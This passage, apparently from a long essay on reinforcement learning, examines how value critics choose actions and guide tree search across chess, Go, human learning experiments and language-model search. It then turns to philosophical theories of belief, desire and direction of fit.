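So the gap between the two critics came from the amount of data, but imitation still performed worse. Ruoss and colleagues suspect this is because its labels contain only the best move and omit everything else Stockfish computed, such as whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost immediately. They expect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap. If so, the results reflect what each network was trained on more than any inherent weakness in stored policies.

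AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that learned from self-play, each have networks for both values and moves. With search switched off, both programs played better when they chose moves by value than when they used the move network. AlphaZero's Elo rating was 1,992 by value and 1,777 with the move network, and Leela's was 2,418 and 2,292. But choosing by value was slower because the value network had to evaluate every legal move separately. This took AlphaZero 127 milliseconds per position, compared with 4.5 for the move network.

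The largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. Its weaknesses are typical of an agent that only compares estimates. The annotation gave every forced win a value of 100%, however many moves it took. In a winning position, several moves might have almost the same top score, so the program could start one winning plan, switch to another, and occasionally fail to win. A discount factor would have scored faster wins slightly higher.

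The programs also don't receive the game's history as input, so they can't detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time, which leads to a draw. The engineers therefore overwrote the estimate for any such move with 50%. This edit to the critic, used in ordinary play, makes the program avoid the repetition if another move has a higher estimate, with no retraining.

The networks learned from Stockfish's estimates rather than through Q-learning, so the experiment tests the critic as a rule for choosing moves, without the overestimation that comes from training on the maximum of estimated values.

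### Telling a Q-learner from an actor by its behaviour

Researchers can edit a program's critic and see whether its next action changes. But with people and animals, they have to infer from behaviour whether values choose actions directly or only train a separate set of preferences.

A common test of habits in animals can't distinguish a Q-learner from an actor-critic. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it is full, and then see whether it still presses when no food comes. As Daw and colleagues explain, an agent that relies on stored values or a stored policy keeps pressing until new experience changes them. Both a Q-learner and an actor-critic would therefore keep pressing.

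A better test gives people choices between options that they learned about separately. In an experiment of this kind, published by James Gold and colleagues in 2012, participants saw four fixed pairs of pictures. In two pairs, the better picture usually won a small sum and the other usually won nothing. In the other two, the better picture usually avoided a loss and the other usually lost money. Participants then chose between new combinations of the pictures, without feedback.

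Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and that the better picture in each pair succeeds 90% of the time and the worse one 10%. A Q-learner stores the average outcome of each picture. In an actor-critic, the critic stores a value for each pair, and the actor adjusts its preferences by the difference between each outcome and that value. If the learner picks both pictures equally often, the critic's values are +0.5 for a winning pair and −0.5 for a losing one.

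| Picture | Q-learner's value | Average error that trains the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent winner | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Infrequent winner | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Frequent loss-avoider | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Frequent loser | −0.9 | −0.4 |

The Q-learner and the actor-critic both choose well within the original pairs. But the actor-critic subtracts the critic's value for each pair as a baseline, which removes the information needed to compare pictures from different pairs. A Q-learner prefers the frequent winner to the frequent loss-avoider, while the actor has no preference. A Q-learner also slightly prefers the infrequent winner, which never leads to a loss, to the frequent loss-avoider, while the actor strongly prefers the loss-avoider.

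Hartmann-Riemer, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2017), in *Deficits in reinforcement learning but no link to apathy*, ran a version of the task with 64 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 19 healthy people, and analysed the 57 patients and 18 controls who learned better than chance. Each pair appeared 40 times, and 64 test choices followed. Every group preferred the frequent winner to the frequent loss-avoider, as a Q-learner would, but also preferred the frequent loss-avoider to the infrequent winner, as an actor would.

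A mixture of the two learners explains both results. If preferences were proportional to the numbers in the table, any mixture with less than 80% weight on the Q-learner would produce this pattern. Gold's team fitted such a hybrid model. *COMPASS*, a paper on software for computational psychiatry, describes that model's key parameter as the extent to which each learner drives behaviour. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* gives the equations for a similar model, in which one error trains both the critic and the actor, and a parameter h sets how much the Q-learner's estimates count in the final choice.

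Gold's team found that patients with severe apathy failed to prefer pictures that often won money to pictures that often avoided a loss, as though they relied more on the actor. Hartmann-Riemer and colleagues found hardly any difference between their groups on that choice (p = 0.79). But they had made the task easier by replacing landscapes with drawings of everyday objects and adding coloured bars to mark gains and losses. The bars may have helped patients remember which pictures could win money, so the failure to replicate doesn't settle whether the original effect is real.

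The choices show that people learn partly by comparing outcomes with their context, but a learner can do that without an actor. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* describes a model that first adjusts each outcome for its context and then learns option values in the ordinary way. A version that mixes adjusted and unadjusted outcomes resembles the hybrid of Q-learner and actor-critic, even though it has only one set of values. The test therefore can't show that a separate actor exists, though it can rule out a pure Q-learner that uses raw rewards.

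In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) studied the effect of context. *The Computational Development of Reinforcement Learning during Adolescence* uses a related task, in which participants learn about eight symbols in four fixed pairs. The better symbol in a pair wins a point, or avoids losing one, 75% of the time, and the other does so 25% of the time. For half the pairs, participants also see what the symbol they rejected would have brought. The infrequent winner is worth +0.25 points on average and the frequent loss-avoider −0.25, so a learner that uses raw rewards has a clearer reason to prefer the infrequent winner than in Gold's task. Seeing both outcomes makes it easier to judge each one against its context, so the design can show whether that information strengthens the effect of context on later choices.

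### Signals in the striatum

Brain imaging is another way to distinguish the two designs. Many theories place both the actor and the critic in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives dopamine. Daw and colleagues describe a common version that places the critic in the lower (ventral) part of the striatum and the actor in the upper (dorsal) part.

In a 2011 study, Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw tested whether signals in the striatum are suited to updating separate action values or a preference between actions. Participants chose repeatedly between two options and saw both the reward they got and the reward they had passed up. To update separate action values, a learner needs an error for each option, which is the option's outcome minus its expected value. The difference between the two outcomes is enough to update a preference. If the chosen option paid 1 and the other 0.4, the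 preference would move by an amount proportional to 0.6, whatever the learner had expected.

Activity in the striatum rose with the reward participants obtained and fell with the reward they missed, but did not vary with the reward they expected. Li and Daw concluded that this signal was better suited to learning a policy than to learning separate action values.

Later results complicate this. In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, participants again learned options' values relative to the alternatives, and striatal activity again rose with the difference between the two outcomes. But it also fell as the expected relative value rose, an effect that Li and Daw had not found. A prediction error should show both effects, so the result suggests that the brain stores relative values and compares outcomes with them. *Distinct prediction errors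 in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* also reports prediction errors for action values in the striatum, though the effect in the ventral striatum narrowly missed significance among the better learners.

Dopamine recordings also provide evidence for direct policy learning. In the conditioning experiment in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, policy learning explained changes in behaviour better than value learning did. In the resulting model, dopamine sets how fast the actor learns. The ventral striatum is part of the actor, whereas the standard account places it in the critic.

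## The critic as evaluator in tree search

A Q-learning agent compares stored estimates for its actions. An agent with a model of its environment can instead predict which states its actions lead to and have the critic score those states. If it looks several steps ahead, it can also discover some of the critic's mistakes before acting on them.

### One step of lookahead

The backgammon program TD-Gammon has no actor. As Tesauro explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), the program rolls the dice, lists the legal moves, scores the position after each one with a neural network and plays the move with the highest expected outcome. It trained by playing against itself, choosing both sides' moves this way and learning from the TD errors.

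TD-Gammon's estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, while master-level play often depends on much smaller differences. Yet version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Tesauro explains that the positions the network compares are one move apart and look very similar, so its errors are about the same for all of them and it still ranks them correctly.

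The program also puts these estimates into a standard formula to decide when to double the stakes. Here a shared error does not cancel, because the formula depends on the size of the estimate and not on a ranking. The only real weaknesses Robertie found in the program's play were minor doubling errors and technical errors in the endgame.

Under edit two, an agent with one step of lookahead compares 1.0 with 1.2 at the junction and immediately turns right. Edit one doesn't affect this choice because the agent never uses the estimate for the junction itself.

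Looking further ahead would expose the error on the right. Later versions of TD-Gammon used a two-ply search (a ply is one player's move), and Tesauro expected a third ply to remove many of the endgame errors. But each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by several hundred, because there are 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each.

### How AlphaZero's search works

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind (2017) trained entirely on games against itself, examines only a tiny part of the tree of possible continuations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to other games under the name AlphaZero.

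Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network with two outputs. One is a probability for each move, called the prior. The other is the critic's estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. For each move a from a position s, the search stores the prior P(s,a), the number of visits N(s,a) and the average score Q(s,a). It then runs a series of simulations, each with three stages:

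1. **Selection.** From the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a) until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The bonus U comes from a formula called PUCT:

   U(s,a) = c P(s,a) √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

   where c is a constant that controls exploration.
2. **Expansion and leaf evaluation.** The network evaluates the new position once. Its probabilities become the priors for the moves from there, and its value estimate becomes the score for this simulation.
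3. **Backup.** The search adds one visit to every move on the path and includes the score in each move's average. The sign depends on whose move it was, since a good position for one player is bad for the other.

After 1,600 simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. (Early in its training games, it instead picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, for variety.) Visit counts are a safer guide than average values because a bad move can have a high average after a single visit, whereas a move gets many visits only if its average stays high or its prior is high.

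The prior determines which moves the search tries first. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from a position. An untried move has a bonus of 4 if its prior is 0.4, but only 0.01 if its prior is 0.001. As a move gets more visits, its bonus shrinks and its average score matters more. A Go player can have up to 362 options, including passing, so without priors, spreading 1,600 simulations evenly would give each move only about four visits. But the search can miss a strong move with a very low prior. In training games, the program adds random noise to the priors at the root (the current position) so that it may try any move.

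Earlier versions of AlphaGo also evaluated positions by playing them out to the end with a fast, simple policy. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts, so it relies on the critic alone to evaluate positions unless a simulation reaches the end of the game. The critic also affects when AlphaGo Zero resigns, which it does if the values of both the current position and the best next one fall below a threshold. Its designers set this threshold so that the program would resign fewer than 5% of winnable games.

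### Edit two in the tree

Suppose both turns at the junction have a prior of 0.5, c is 1 and an untried turn has a Q of zero. The turns start with tied scores, and the search happens to try the right one first. The first simulation stops just after the right turn, where the faulty critic gives a value of 1.2. The second goes one step further and reaches the real reward of 0.6, so the average for the right turn falls to 0.9, below the left turn's true value of 1.0.

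| Simulation | Turn | Score | Average for right | Visits, left–right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0–1 |
| 2 | right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0–2 |
| 3 | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0–3 |
| 4 | right | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0–4 |
| 5 | left | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1–4 |
| 6 to 9 | left | 1.0 each time | 0.75 | 5–4 |

After seven simulations, the agent would still turn right because that action has more visits. After nine, it correctly turns left. A Q-learner has to make the wrong turn at least once to discover the mistake, but here the search reveals it before the agent moves.

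The search can correct the critic's errors only if it reaches places beyond them. If the right-hand road had k places on it, each with an estimate of 1.2, the first k visits would all score 1.2. After n visits, where n is larger than k, the average would be 0.6 + 0.6k/n, which falls below 1.0 only when n exceeds 1.5k. A road with 22 places would therefore need 34 visits, and if the road forked at every place, the search might never reach the end. An agent with too few simulations would act on the critic's error just as TD-Gammon would.

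A ladder in Go is a long forced sequence in which one player chases a group of stones, sometimes from one side of the board to the other. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero mastered them surprisingly late in training.

The first edit again has no effect at the junction, but it could mislead a search that started one step earlier and treated the junction as a leaf.

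### Training on the results of search

Searching does not change the critic, so on its next visit to the junction the agent would start again from the estimate of 1.2. AlphaGo Zero makes lasting improvements by training its network on the games it plays. For each position in a game, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the critic's estimate, z is +1 or −1 according to who won, p(a) is the prior and π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave each move. The first term trains the critic on the actual result, without bootstrapping. The second trains the prior to imitate the search.

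Search usually selects much stronger moves than the prior alone, so using its moves as training targets improves the prior, which then guides later searches better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a tight coupling between search and training. The critic and the prior share most of their network. In a comparison on the same training games, sharing slightly reduced accuracy at predicting moves but made the critic more accurate and increased playing strength by around 600 Elo.

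The critic therefore affects the agent's moves even when search is off. At the junction, the prior learns to turn left if the search goes deep enough to correct the error, and right otherwise. An agent that had learned to turn right would keep doing so even if an engineer then deleted the critic and switched off the search.

### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model to use in place of those rules.

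*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes MuZero's three parts. An encoder turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third function gives a prior over actions and a value estimate for each hidden state. The search works much as in AlphaZero, except that the dynamics function predicts every position beyond the root.

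Training adjusts MuZero's whole model to predict future rewards, values and search results, but not what the next screen or board will look like. Training the critic therefore helps determine which features of the world the model represents.

MuZero's value targets also differ from AlphaGo Zero's. They are n-step returns that end with the value computed by the search instead of the critic's own estimate. The critic therefore trains on the search's partial corrections to its estimates, but also on any errors that the search relied on and could not correct.

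### Search as policy optimisation

AlphaZero's designers wrote the PUCT formula by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a problem familiar from policy training. Let y be a probability distribution over the A available actions. After N simulations, the shares of visits come close to the y that maximises

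Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − w KL(P, y), with w = c√N / (A + N)

The first term rewards putting probability on actions with high average scores. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that SAC uses, here measuring how far y departs from the prior P. Grill and colleagues proved that each simulation goes to the action for which one more visit would increase this objective fastest. The exact solution is

y(a) = w P(a) / (K − Q(a))

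where K is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The weight w on the prior shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on Q, and therefore on the critic. At the junction, with equal priors, c = 1 and correct averages of 1.0 for left and 0.6 for right, the solution gives a left turn a probability of 89% after 100 simulations and 99% after 10,000. But if the error on the right lies beyond the search's reach, so that the average there stays at 1.2, the probability of turning right is 81% after 100 simulations and 98% after 10,000. More search therefore makes the wrong turn more likely unless it also reaches far enough to reveal the error.

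The visit counts only approximate this solution, and they lag behind the averages. In the table above, the left has the higher average from the fifth simulation onwards but leads on visits only after the ninth. Grill's team therefore built a version of MuZero that computes the exact solution and uses it to search, act and train the prior. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, this version did much better than ordinary MuZero when both used five simulations per move, and the two were roughly level from about 24. At five simulations, most of the improvement came from giving the prior a better training target.

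### How much search contributes

AlphaGo Zero's final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Its rating fell to 3,055 when it played the move with the highest prior, without searching. By then the prior contained much of what search had found during training, so even alone it was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 and had a rating of 3,144 with search.

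This comparison does not separate search's effect at acting time from its effect on training, because both players used the same trained network. Hamrick and colleagues separated the two effects by training versions of MuZero that used search for some purposes and not others. They tested these versions on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9 × 9 board. The scoring scale sets an untrained policy at 0% and the full MuZero at 100%.

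| What the agent used full search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets for the prior | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

In most tasks, search helped mainly by producing better training targets and experience. After training, search helped strongly only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. Deep search was often unnecessary during training too. Even in Go and Sokoban, looking two steps ahead was enough to learn a reasonably good prior.

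More search after training sometimes lowered performance. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below that of the standard agent, which used between 10 and 150. Errors in the learned model may explain this, since they accumulate over long imagined sequences. But in a maze game with unfamiliar mazes, performance declined even when the agents searched with a perfect simulator, although the decline appeared at 3,125 simulations rather than at 125, as it did with the learned model. Since a perfect simulator has no model errors, the decline with it must come from the critic or the prior.

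The same paper shows how much the critic depends on the prior. Hamrick's team replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even with the perfect simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of this search compare the actions' values one step ahead. The agent did far worse this way than by following the prior alone.

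This is probably because the critic learned mostly from states that the policy visits. Its errors are larger after actions that the policy rarely takes, and a search that tries every action finds the ones the critic overestimates. MuZero's usual search mostly avoids those rarely taken actions because they have low priors. The result is not universal, since AlphaZero played better in the chess comparison described earlier when it chose by value than when it used its move network. A critic can evidently be good enough to choose actions alone, but strong play with search does not show that a particular critic is.

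### When a Go program misjudges a position

An opponent can look for positions that a program evaluates badly and steer the game towards them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to do this against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that combines a neural network with tree search. The adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by provoking serious blunders. They are otherwise poor players, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs beat them easily.

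In the best-known attack, the adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until the stones can no longer be saved. As with the long road at the junction, the evaluation is wrong at every step and the refutation lies many moves ahead. The critic may not be the only cause, because the search can also miss the danger if the prior gives too little probability to the moves that would reveal it.

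Adversaries trained only against KataGo also beat other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The attack still worked against versions of KataGo that had trained on games against the adversaries. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tried more defences, including replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which has a very different structure. The transformer version reached superhuman strength, but none of the defences withstood newly trained adversaries.

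People were still discussing the weakness in 2026. In August, Ke Jie, a winner of eight world titles who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that chaotic, weak-looking play now beats the top programs, even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage. This is his own account, reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), not the result of a controlled test.

People get much less far with ordinary strong play. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and had five hours of thinking time while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. A program can thus be stronger than every human in normal games and still lose badly in positions that normal games seldom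 reach.

### Reusing a PPO critic to write text

A critic can change roles without any change to its parameters. During training, PPO uses its critic only to grade tokens. After training, most developers keep the policy and discard the critic.

In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the critic, or value model, and used it in a tree search during text generation. Each position in the tree is an unfinished text, and each move adds a token. The search needs no learned model of the environment, because appending the token gives the exact next state. The policy supplies the priors and the critic evaluates the leaves. The resulting text scored better on the intended goal than text from the policy alone.

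A PPO critic suits evaluation in tree search because it was trained to score unfinished texts written by the same policy. In Liu's system, editing the critic after training could change the next token.

Search, however, depends on comparing possible next steps. In the VinePPO experiments, the PPO critic did this little better than chance for most of training. When a search stops before the answer is complete, such errors directly affect the choice.

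### Search with critics in recent language models

More recent systems often train a critic specifically for search. *KARL* (2026), which concerns agents that look up information and answer questions, uses value-guided search. At every step, such as writing a query or a summary, the language model proposes several continuations. A separate critic with four billion parameters estimates how likely each is to lead to success, and the agent keeps the one rated highest. The agent runs the whole search several times and combines the answers.

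This is essentially TD-Gammon's method, with a language model proposing the moves. Within a single run, the agent never looks past a continuation before committing to it, so it cannot correct an overestimate as AlphaZero's search can. Combining several runs helps only if the critic's mistakes differ between them.

*ReST-RL* (2025) searches for computer programs that solve coding problems. During the search, it uses the critic's scores instead of generating complete trial solutions, which saves computation. The critic also chooses among the finished candidates at the end. Using one critic for both jobs puts all the scores on the same scale, but if the critic overrates some kind of faulty program, it can steer the search toward such programs and then select one. A separate test of the finished programs would be more likely to catch the error.

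The training data for these critics can come from search. *Jupiter* (2025), a system for data analysis in computational notebooks, first runs a tree search without the trained critic and records the average score, or Q-value, of each step. A language model with an added output then learns to predict these Q-values. AlphaZero, by contrast, trains its prior on visit counts. In some tests, Jupiter's search then ran without an exploration bonus, which makes it faster to commit to a promising step but less likely to return to one that the critic scores too low.

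Other work addresses how to assign a value to every token when only the finished text receives a reward. The usual approach trains the critic to predict that reward from every partial text. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) instead requires only that the token values match the reward in aggregate. The values can then vary more from one token to the next, which leaves the critic freer to single out decisive tokens. However, many sets of token values meet this requirement, and some would rank the next tokens incorrectly.

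*Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026) uses search during training, as AlphaZero does. A critic guides the search for solutions to math problems, and the language model is trained on these solutions along with ones it generates without search. The critic therefore influences the model's later answers even when the model is used without search.

This critic stays frozen throughout training, unlike AlphaZero's. That keeps the search signal stable, but the value of a half-finished solution depends on the model that will finish it. A step that usually led to failure at the start may be a good one once the model has improved, and a frozen critic would still rank it low. The paper's approximate guarantee that search improves the policy also weakens as the critic's errors grow. As future work, the paper proposes training the critic alongside the model and checking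 how well it ranks candidate steps, to detect when it needs retraining.

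## Belief, desire and direction of fit

Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling beliefs from desires. These tests can help decide whether a critic that chooses actions resembles a desire or is still only a prediction.

### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the detective's record both include butter but the man bought jam instead, the man made a mistake in shopping and the detective made one in recording. A belief is like the record because it should match the world, while a desire is like the list because its owner tries to make the world match it. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

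Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of what beliefs and desires do. According to Smith, a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception that contradicts it, whereas a desire tends to survive a perception that it is unsatisfied and to dispose the person to satisfy it. Someone who opens the fridge and sees no milk stops believing that there is milk in it, but if they wanted milk there, they still want it and may go out to buy some.

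This version suits software because it concerns only causes and effects. An engineer can give an agent evidence that conflicts with one of its states and observe whether the state changes or the agent acts.

### Objections to Smith's test

In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) object that Smith's test depends on an unclear notion of perception. In ordinary speech, someone who perceives that the road is wet also believes that it is wet. If Smith means this, he is using belief to define belief. The phrase "a perception that not p", which Bromwich quotes from Smith, invites this objection. Smith's wording "a perception with the content that not p" avoids it, because a person can have such a perception and think it an illusion. But the test then fails to count some beliefs as beliefs. Experienced drivers often see what look like puddles on a hot, dry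 road, and they have no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

Sobel and Copp give further cases. Fred is sure it won't rain, though he agrees that the enormous black clouds make rain look likely. His belief survives the contrary appearance, so by the test it seems to be a wish. Sue, a fair-weather fan, wants the 49ers to win but switches to another team when they start losing. Her desire disappears when she sees contrary evidence, so by the test it seems to be a belief that they will win.

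One repair would require the person to treat the perception as evidence against p, but treating something as evidence is itself a belief, so the definition is circular again. Another repair would replace the perception with any mental state whose content is that p is false. But contentment at never having seen Paris tends to remove the desire to see it, so this definition would misclassify some desires.

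The main alternative is the normative view, on which a belief that conflicts with the world ought to change, while a desire that conflicts with the world need not. Sobel and Copp reply that this reverses the order of explanation. They argue that a state ought to respond to evidence because it is a belief, so something else must make it a belief. Some philosophers still defend the normative view, as *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) does.

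Both versions need care when applied to a critic's estimate. Engineers regard an inaccurate estimate as a fault in the critic whatever its role, so a norm of accuracy applies to all critics and can't distinguish their roles. The first half of Smith's test has a different problem. If a critic's learning is switched off, its estimates stay the same whatever happens, like Fred's belief about the rain, but this surely doesn't turn a prediction into a desire. The second half, whether the state disposes its owner to act, is more informative. Sobel and Copp expect a successful account of belief and desire to use a variety of functional differences.

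### The content of an estimate

To apply Smith's test to a critic, we need to specify p. If the critic estimates a state's value at 5, the obvious candidate is "the expected return from this state is 5". So far, the estimate behaves like a belief, because this statement can be accurate or inaccurate, and further training will lower the estimate if returns average only 3.

It is harder to say what would satisfy the estimate if it were a desire. An agent that wanted this p to be true would aim for an average return of exactly 5. If it found a route worth 8, it would have to refuse the route or throw away the extra 3. An agent with an estimate of −5 would have to seek a loss. The agents in the previous sections do none of this, because they use estimates to get more reward, not to make the estimates come true.

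Several estimates form a ranking, which looks more like a desire. At the junction, estimates of 1.0 for left and 0.6 for right rank left above right, and an agent can act on that ranking by turning left. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, also starts from rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that a theorist can calculate the strength of each preference from a large enough set of preferences between pairs of options.

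The numbers that decision theorists derive from preferences have no fixed unit, so doubling them all leaves the preferences unchanged. A critic's estimates predict actual amounts of reward, so doubling them to 2.0 and 1.2 makes both wrong, even though a greedy agent still turns left.

A ranking can still be a belief. "Left brings more reward than right" is true at the junction, and edit two makes the critic's ranking false by raising its estimate for the right to 1.2. A PPO critic also contains a ranking of the two sides, but the actor selects the turn without using it. A ranking can therefore be a preference, but whether it is one depends on how the agent uses it.

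### States with both directions of fit

Some philosophers think one mental state can have both directions of fit. They call such states "besires". The idea appeals to those who think a moral conviction can move people to act without a separate desire.

Millikan (1995) gives a more detailed account in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, whose title refers to the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One of her examples is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call's function is to bring her chicks to the food to eat, so it directs them. It can do this only if there is food where the hen is, so it also describes the situation. Millikan uses "function" to mean the effect that explains why things of a given type continue to be reproduced.

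In her account, the call leads directly to movement. The chicks don't first form a belief about the food and combine it with a desire to eat to work out what to do. Millikan therefore considers such signals more primitive than beliefs and desires, which are useful only to an animal that can combine them. She suggests that human intentions also have both directions of fit, since an intention to travel on Friday guides the traveller's actions and serves as a prediction to plan around.

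An action value in a Q-learning agent looks somewhat similar. An estimate of 1.0 for turning left describes the expected return and helps to cause the turn, without a separate desire for reward. However, it causes a left turn only because the estimate for turning right is lower, so the comparison between the estimates is what directs the agent, if anything does.

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that Millikan's approach gives every representation both descriptive and directive content. On the standard version of her theory, one system produces a representation and another uses it. The system that uses it has the function of producing some effect, and normally needs some condition to hold in order to succeed. The condition gives the representation its descriptive content, and the effect gives it its directive content. Every representation involves both a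 condition and an effect, so none is purely a belief or purely a desire. This undermines a main attraction of the theory, which was supposed to explain how pure desires and pure beliefs could develop from simpler signals.

A defender of the theory could say that only representations tied to a particular response are directive. The belief that there is an umbrella in the closet would then be purely descriptive, because people can use it in many ways. In reply, Artiga imagines that different beavers respond differently to the warning splash of another beaver's tail, by hiding, running or guarding the burrow. The splash represents danger because danger is what makes all these responses useful. It still has a set of effects that it is supposed to produce, so it is still directive by the theory's rule. The restriction also fails to explain pure desires, because any directive representation would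 still have descriptive content.

If Artiga is right, the label "pushmi-pullyu" is not useful for sorting critics, because even a baseline has a user, the training algorithm, whose function is to improve the actor. It is more useful to ask whether an estimate's function is to produce an action or a change in parameters.

### What theories of desire look for

Direction of fit is only one way to identify desires. The main theories differ over which feature is essential.

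| Theory | What it is to desire p | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring p about | A nervous tennis player may be disposed to serve in the way he believes will lose the point |
| Function | Having a state whose function is to produce action that brings p about | A belief that p is good might have the same function |
| Learning | Using representations of p to drive reward-based learning | A creature that could neither move nor feel could have desires |
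| Appearance | p appearing good | Rats seem to have desires but no notion of goodness |
| Cluster | Having enough of the features typical of desire | It is often vague how many are enough |

The action theory of desire is the most widely held, and Smith is one of its best-known defenders. The theory includes belief because a disposition alone isn't enough for desire. A woman who tends to stutter, for example, doesn't necessarily want to stutter. Warren Quinn gives a similar example, Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it.

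The appearance theory, which Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie developed separately, treats a desire as something like a perception. A thing can look good to someone who believes it isn't, much as a hot road can look wet to a driver who knows it is dry.

Cluster theories come in two forms. Functionalists look for an internal state that plays enough of the causal roles of desire, so a critic is at least a candidate for being a desire. Interpretationists attribute desires to a whole organism based on its behaviour. For them, an agent might have desires even if none of its components is a desire.

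The learning theory of desire comes closest to reinforcement learning. Fred Dretske proposed that desires determine which outcomes drive reward-based learning. Timothy Schroeder developed this into a full theory, in which desires are the mechanisms of such learning. He argued from neuroscience that the dopamine system is a common cause of the action, pleasure and attention that people associate with desire.

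In a reinforcement learning agent, both the reward and the critic contribute to the learning signal. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, discusses the same issue in the brain, where one signal tracks received reward and another tracks expected reward. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the brain's response to received reward, while Pober identifies them with expected reward, which corresponds to the critic.

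Pober motivates this choice with the example of Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. Homer buys one as an adult, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, he did not desire the bar, though he may have wanted a taste that he wrongly expected it to have. Pober thinks it more natural to say that he wanted the bar and was disappointed. Expectation also fits the timing better, since a desire has to move someone before the reward arrives.

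Arpaly and Schroeder had already rejected this option on the grounds that an expectation is a prediction, which can be true or false, while a desire can be neither. Pober replies, drawing on Bence Nanay, that what a state represents is separate from what its owner does with it. The belief that tomorrow will be sunny and the desire for a sunny tomorrow both represent a sunny tomorrow. If the day turns out grey, the person should give up the belief, but if she had a weather machine, she could satisfy the desire by changing the weather.

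This reply also suggests a way around the problem of what would satisfy an estimate of 5. On Pober's theory, the agent desires what it expects to be rewarding, which at the junction would be the place on the left. The estimate of 1.0 might then measure how strong the desire is, and the agent would not be trying to make its return equal exactly 1.0.

The two theories differ on whether an inflated expectation of reward is part of a desire. Drug addiction makes the brain overpredict the reward from the drug. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that some of an addict's motivation doesn't come from desire, which makes the addict less blameworthy. Pober counts the inflated expectation as part of the desire. The same question applies to the agent in edit two, which either has a stronger desire to turn right or has only made a false prediction about turning right.

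### Lewis against desire as belief

In *Desire as belief* (1988), Lewis argued against a precise version of the idea that wanting something is the same as believing it good. He defended a view associated with David Hume, that only desires move people to act and beliefs just guide them towards what they desire. If wanting something were the same as believing it good, a critic's estimate might qualify as a desire simply because it is a belief about what is good.

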